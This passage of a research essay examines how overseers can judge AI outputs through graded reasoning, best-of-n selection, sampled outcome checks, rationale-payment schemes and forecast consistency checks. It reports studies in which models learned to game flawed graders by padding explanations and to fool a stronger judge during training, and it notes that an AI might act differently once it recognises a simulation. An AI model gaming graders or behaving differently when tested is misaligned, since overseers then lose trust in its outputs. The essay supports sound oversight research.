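| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

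If an overseer picks the answer with the best-graded reasoning from ten candidates, that answer will on average be 0.31 standard deviations better than the mean when grades correlate with answer quality at r = 0.2, and 0.77 better at r = 0.5. Those gains put the pick at about the 62nd and 78th percentiles. It will still be worse than the average candidate about 38% of the time at r = 0.2 and 20% at r = 0.5. Better grading helps more than extra candidates here, since choosing from ten at r = 0.5 gives a better answer on average than choosing from a thousand at r = 0.2.

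Under the formula, at r = 0.2, the winner of ten has a grade 1.54 standard deviations above average but is only 0.31 standard deviations above average in quality. An overseer who assumed that quality was as far above average as the grade would expect five times the actual gain.

Current models can do much better than r = 0.2 on some kinds of research. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose changes to working solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions, then ran the changes. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested averaging in the predictions of a second model, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models predicted the results of 269 such ideas. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance, which corresponds to r = 0.7. By the formula, its top-ranked idea should deliver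 about 70% of the best idea's gain. The figure for the weakest model, Kimi K3, was 36%.

These numbers probably overstate how well the models would select ideas. The researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that outcomes would spread in both directions. A developer choosing among ideas that were all meant to help would see a narrower spread, which usually lowers correlations. Accuracy also varied by task, with Opus 5.5 explaining 94% of the variance on one and 39% on another. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't replace them. Their study does weaken the objection about implementation. When two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result, although the models sometimes turned open-ended ideas into different experiments.

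### Why the gain shrinks at the top

The r in the formula has to be the correlation among the candidates the overseer is choosing between, but published correlations often measure something else. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts. Across the whole set, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Picking the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the possible gain, less than half the 47% that this correlation might suggest.

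Much of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew poor responses from every model, and GPT-5 gave those responses low scores, but that doesn't help anyone choose among four responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about twenty different scores, so two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. When it compared two responses directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21%, although a few of those pairs included a deliberately bad response.

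The ministry could make the same mistake. A grader might give higher marks to forecasts about stable, well-documented countries, which are also easier to forecast accurately. The grades would then correlate with accuracy across countries but be useless for choosing among ten forecasts about the same neighbouring country.

Grades can also be informative mainly at the bottom of the range, as the fitted scores for forecasters' explanations were. In an extreme case, grades perfectly identify the worst third of answers but are the same for all the others. Their correlation with quality is 0.77, and the formula predicts a gain of 1.19 standard deviations from ten candidates. But the overseer can only avoid the worst third and pick at random from the rest, which gains 0.55. With a hundred candidates, the formula predicts a gain of 1.93, but the actual gain is still 0.55.

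### Training against the grade

The formula assumes that the candidates come from the population in which the developers measured r. Training changes that population, because the AI learns to produce whatever raises the grade, including kinds of answers that were too rare to affect the original measurement.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. A program could list exactly which facts settled the decision in each of 124,416 possible situations, so it could compute the true quality of an explanation. The researchers trained the model on scores from several flawed graders while tracking the true score.

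One grader checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite nearly everything, which always passes that check. In one explanation it cited eight facts when three were enough. The grade reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.871. The damage appeared in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, but its size varied a lot.

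Checking only the decision didn't help either. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so almost all of them earned full marks, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Outcome checking therefore has limits, as grading does, because it can't improve the reasoning when every answer already gets the outcome right.

Some grader flaws were fairly harmless. A grader that confused closely related facts still ranked explanations in roughly the right order, and training against it worked about as well as training on the ground truth. Random errors weakened the training but did not lead the model to pad its explanations, presumably because there was no consistent mistake to exploit. Developers therefore need to know the direction of a grader's errors as well as their frequency.

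Outcomes must still be checked even when a second, stronger grader is available, because models can learn to fool that grader too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a stronger judge, then used them to train other models on tasks without checkable answers. With judges that gave a score directly, the models' rewards kept rising while the stronger judge's scores began to fall. With judges that reasoned first, the stronger judge's scores rose too, but because the models had learned to fool it. The two kinds of judge had looked much more alike when grading a fixed set of answers, so that test gave little warning of what happened in training.

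### Sorting tasks by when the truth arrives

How far an overseer can rely on a grade depends partly on when, if ever, the truth will arrive to correct it.

| When the truth arrives | Example | What a grade for reasoning can decide | Outcome checking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | A program with good tests | Which candidates to test first, and whether a right answer rests on bad reasoning | Every answer |
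| Late | A research idea | Which ideas to try first, and what to do in the meantime | Every result that comes in, including some from ideas with low grades |
| Only in aggregate | A 15% chance of default | Whether to reject this forecast for a visible fault | Dozens or hundreds of similar forecasts |
| Never | Whether a country would have defaulted without a loan | Whether the argument has a visible fault | Impossible directly, so the overseer has to test the grader on related questions |

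When an answer can be checked immediately and with little effort, as with a formal proof of an agreed statement, an overseer has little reason to accept it based on a grade of its reasoning. But the check has to cover what the overseer cares about, since a program can pass weak tests and still fail to do what its users need.

When outcomes won't be known until later, overseers can use the grade to set priorities. For example, an overseer with a hundred research ideas and money for ten can fund the ten with the highest grades. The best-of-n formula gives a rough estimate of how much the grade improves that choice, and the results can later show whether the grade was a good basis for it.

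The ministry's forecast can be checked only late and in aggregate. Suppose the true chance of default is 15% on every loan, one AI correctly says 15% each time, and another says 5%. After a single loan, the worse AI will have the better Brier score if the country repays, which happens 85% of the time. After ten independent loans, it still leads 20% of the time and ties 35% of the time. After fifty, it leads 11% of the time. A regional crisis could make several countries default together, in which case the ministry would learn less from fifty loans than from fifty independent ones.

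Waiting does not help with the last category, because once the ministry has lent, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had refused. The official can still reject an argument with a visible fault. Any further confidence has to come from the grader's record on questions whose answers can be checked, and that record may not carry over to questions like this.

### Fitting a grader to known outcomes

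Developers can fit a grader to questions with known outcomes, as was done to score forecasters' explanations, and then apply it to questions whose outcomes are still unknown. Wen, Si and colleagues did this for research ideas. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods in which the better method was known, and let it search older papers.

On 1,585 newer pairs, the trained system picked the winner 77% of the time, while untrained models did about as well as chance. On the 45 pairs that experts also judged, the system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, though with so few pairs the gap could be due to chance. The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' experiment.

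The drop from 77% to 63.6% is a concern because published papers mostly report new methods that worked, so a grader trained on them may partly learn what gets published rather than what works. The researchers found that the system was not especially sensitive to how recent an idea was, how long its description was or whether it came from a famous laboratory, which rules out some obvious shortcuts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards.

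Training on outcomes also didn't produce a better judge whose reasons an overseer could inspect. GPT-4.1 scored 77% when trained to name the winner directly, but only 48% when trained to write out its reasoning first, using its own explanations that had led to right answers. An overseer who used the higher-scoring version would have to trust its verdicts based on its record alone, without seeing its reasons.

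Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, try to bring the known outcomes closer to the unknown one. To judge a solution to a hard mathematics problem, they show it to a model and ask the model to solve related problems with known answers:

usefulness of a solution = average accuracy on the related problems after reading it

In one example, a wrong solution confused two quantities and reached 170 instead of 11,504. A related problem asked for the same number in a slightly different structure, so a model that copied the confusion would get that problem wrong too. When GPT-OSS-120B graded solutions directly, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time. Ranking solutions by how much they helped the model solve related problems raised this to 76.3%. With a smaller version of the model, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 74.6%.

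This design needs someone to supply related problems that depend on the same idea. Son and colleagues paid mathematicians about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. Those mathematicians already understood the original problem, but when a problem is still open, nobody can be sure which variants depend on the same idea. The ministry could try something similar by testing whether the AI's two pages help a second forecaster predict the next few bond payments. That would test the AI's understanding of the country's finances, but not its judgment about an election three years away.

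### Checking a random sample

An overseer who can't check every outcome can check a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen accepted answers contain no errors, the error rate among all accepted answers is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the overseer would have to check about 3,000 and again find no errors.

A sample can also correct the grader's overall verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating an AI judge's verdicts as the truth, and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of how often a system succeeds. In the simplest version, with H and F again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and a the share it accepts overall,

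share of answers that are right = (a − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers (H = 0.80) and 30% of wrong ones (F = 0.30). If it accepts 70% of an AI's answers, then 80% of the AI's answers are right. If the AI then learns to write more convincing wrong answers and F rises to 0.50, the same 70% acceptance rate means that only 67% are right. The overseer would see no change in this rate, so they need to check H and F again whenever the AI changes.

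The sample of checked answers should include some that the overseer would have rejected. Suppose grades correlate at 0.5 with quality across all research ideas, but a laboratory tests only the top-graded tenth. Within that tenth the correlation will be about 0.23, and the laboratory may wrongly conclude that the grades are nearly worthless. It will also miss good ideas with low grades. Si and colleagues could measure how well the grades worked because they assigned ideas at random instead of testing only those with the highest grades.

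Random checking requires a weaker assumption about transfer than fitting a grader does, provided that every answer has some chance of being checked. The hardest tasks often don't meet this condition. For example, if the ministry can check only six-month forecasts, even a good sample of them will include no five-year forecasts.

### Paying for rationales that improve a forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, propose paying for a rationale according to what it does for the reader's accuracy. Experts, who could be people or AIs, report one at a time to a supervisor. Each gives a probability and a rationale, and the supervisor then updates a probability of its own. Once the outcome is known, the payment is

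payment = a × [log(supervisor's probability after) − log(supervisor's probability before)]

where both probabilities are those the supervisor gave to what actually happened, and a sets the size of the payment.

Suppose the official starts with a 10% chance of default and moves to 15% after reading a rationale. With a = 1 and natural logarithms, the expert gains 0.405 if the country defaults and loses 0.057 if it doesn't. On average, the expert gains 0.012 if the true chance is 15% and loses 0.011 if it was 10% all along. An expert whose persuasive rationale moves the official in the wrong direction therefore loses money on average, which wouldn't happen if readers rewarded rationales for being convincing.

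The rationales matter because several experts may rely on the same press release. Under the paper's assumptions, a supervisor who sees the rationales can discount the repetition and reach better forecasts sooner. The supervisor has to commit to ignoring reports without rationales, since otherwise an expert could save effort by sending only a number.

The guarantee of honesty is stronger for experts' probabilities than for their reasons. An expert earns the same payment for any rationale, even a false one, that produces the same change in the supervisor's forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, because a false rationale would mislead later experts and make those forecasts less accurate. The whole analysis assumes that everyone updates their beliefs rationally and expects the others to be truthful, and the paper reports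 no experiments.

For questions that never resolve, the paper describes a variant that stops at a random moment and scores each expert against the supervisor's final belief. An expert who misleads the supervisor risks being corrected by a later expert, but only if later experts can spot the error. If the experts all come from the same AI model and share its mistakes, the mechanism would reward them for agreeing. This seems the most likely way for it to fail on harder questions, where fewer experts can correct a mistake.

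### Logical consistency as an early signal

Forecasts can contradict each other long before anyone knows which is wrong. If the AI gives a 15% chance of default within five years and a 20% chance of default within two, at least one number must be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI forecasters that contradict themselves less are also more accurate.

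They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For a forecaster that gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it is about 0.01, the threshold the researchers used for failing a check.

They ran ten kinds of check on about a dozen forecasters, many of them versions of the same few models, and compared the results with Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The researchers used two measures of inconsistency, so each cell gives two figures:

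| Check | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 and 0.67 | −0.36 and −0.13 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 and 0.87 | 0.71 and 0.69 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 and 0.85 | 0.49 and 0.66 |

The conditional check might ask for the chance of a recession, the chance of default if there is a recession, and the chance of both. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. Some of the check's success may reflect general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The combined consistency checks correlated more strongly on both sets, but with so few forecasters the difference isn't reliable.

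These correlations could help the ministry choose between two AIs. They are much less useful for judging whether 15% is right, since a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and wrong. If a forecaster gives everything a 50% chance, its probabilities for an event and its opposite will always add up to 100%.

Consistency can also easily become a worse indicator of accuracy when forecasts are adjusted to improve it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts more often passed the checks they had targeted, but accuracy and consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually test whether consistency indicates accuracy over several years. For now, the evidence comes from 2024 models and questions that resolved within months. Applying it to a five-year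 forecast by a more capable AI assumes that consistency and accuracy will be related in the same way.

### How much to rely on outcomes

The history of science is a good argument for using outcomes and reasoning together. Scientists have repeatedly settled questions that nobody could answer when they began, in large part through experiments. But many fields also advance for years without new experiments, and whatever progress philosophers make comes almost entirely from argument.

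In science, reviewers' approval has also diverged from outcomes. During the replication crisis, researchers in several fields repeated published experiments and could not reproduce many striking results. Reviewers had judged those papers by their methods and arguments, and authors had learned what reviewers liked. Repeating the experiments exposed the problem, in some cases decades after publication.

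In a market, an inventor can be rewarded for a promising idea before anyone knows whether it works, because investors will pay today for what it may earn later. Srinivasan and colleagues compare their scheme to "AI safety via market making", a 2020 proposal by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in which an AI tries to change a person's belief as much as possible.

The comparison with science has a weakness. Many scientists are honest because they care about the problem, so it is hard to know how much credit experiments, peer review and other institutions deserve. An AI in training may not care about the problem, so a system that works for scientists could work much less well for the AI.

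A lucky forecaster can outscore a better one on outcomes for years, as the loan example shows, and reasoning is then the only available evidence about which to trust. When outcomes take a long time to arrive, the AI that made the forecasts may be obsolete before they resolve, and its record may be of little use for judging its replacement.

People and AIs can game outcomes too. A forecaster who chooses which questions to answer can build an excellent record on easy ones. A widely believed forecast of default can raise a country's borrowing costs and help cause the default. Even an outcome reward that nobody games can discourage ambition. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a program ran a model's research ideas and rewarded the model for the results. Training improved the average result but not the best one, which is what a laboratory seeking a breakthrough needs. The best result may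 not have improved partly because ideas whose code failed to run earned nothing.

The strongest reason not to wait for outcomes is that some of them are disasters. An overseer can't responsibly test an AI's claim that it can safely run a power grid by letting it run one. In the forecasting tournament, people judged on both reasoning and accuracy were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, but their mistakes harmed nobody. For the power grid, the overseer could examine the AI's reasoning and also test the AI on a simulated grid, where failure does little harm. Those trials produce real outcomes, but for a different task, and an AI that can recognise a simulation may behave differently on the real grid.
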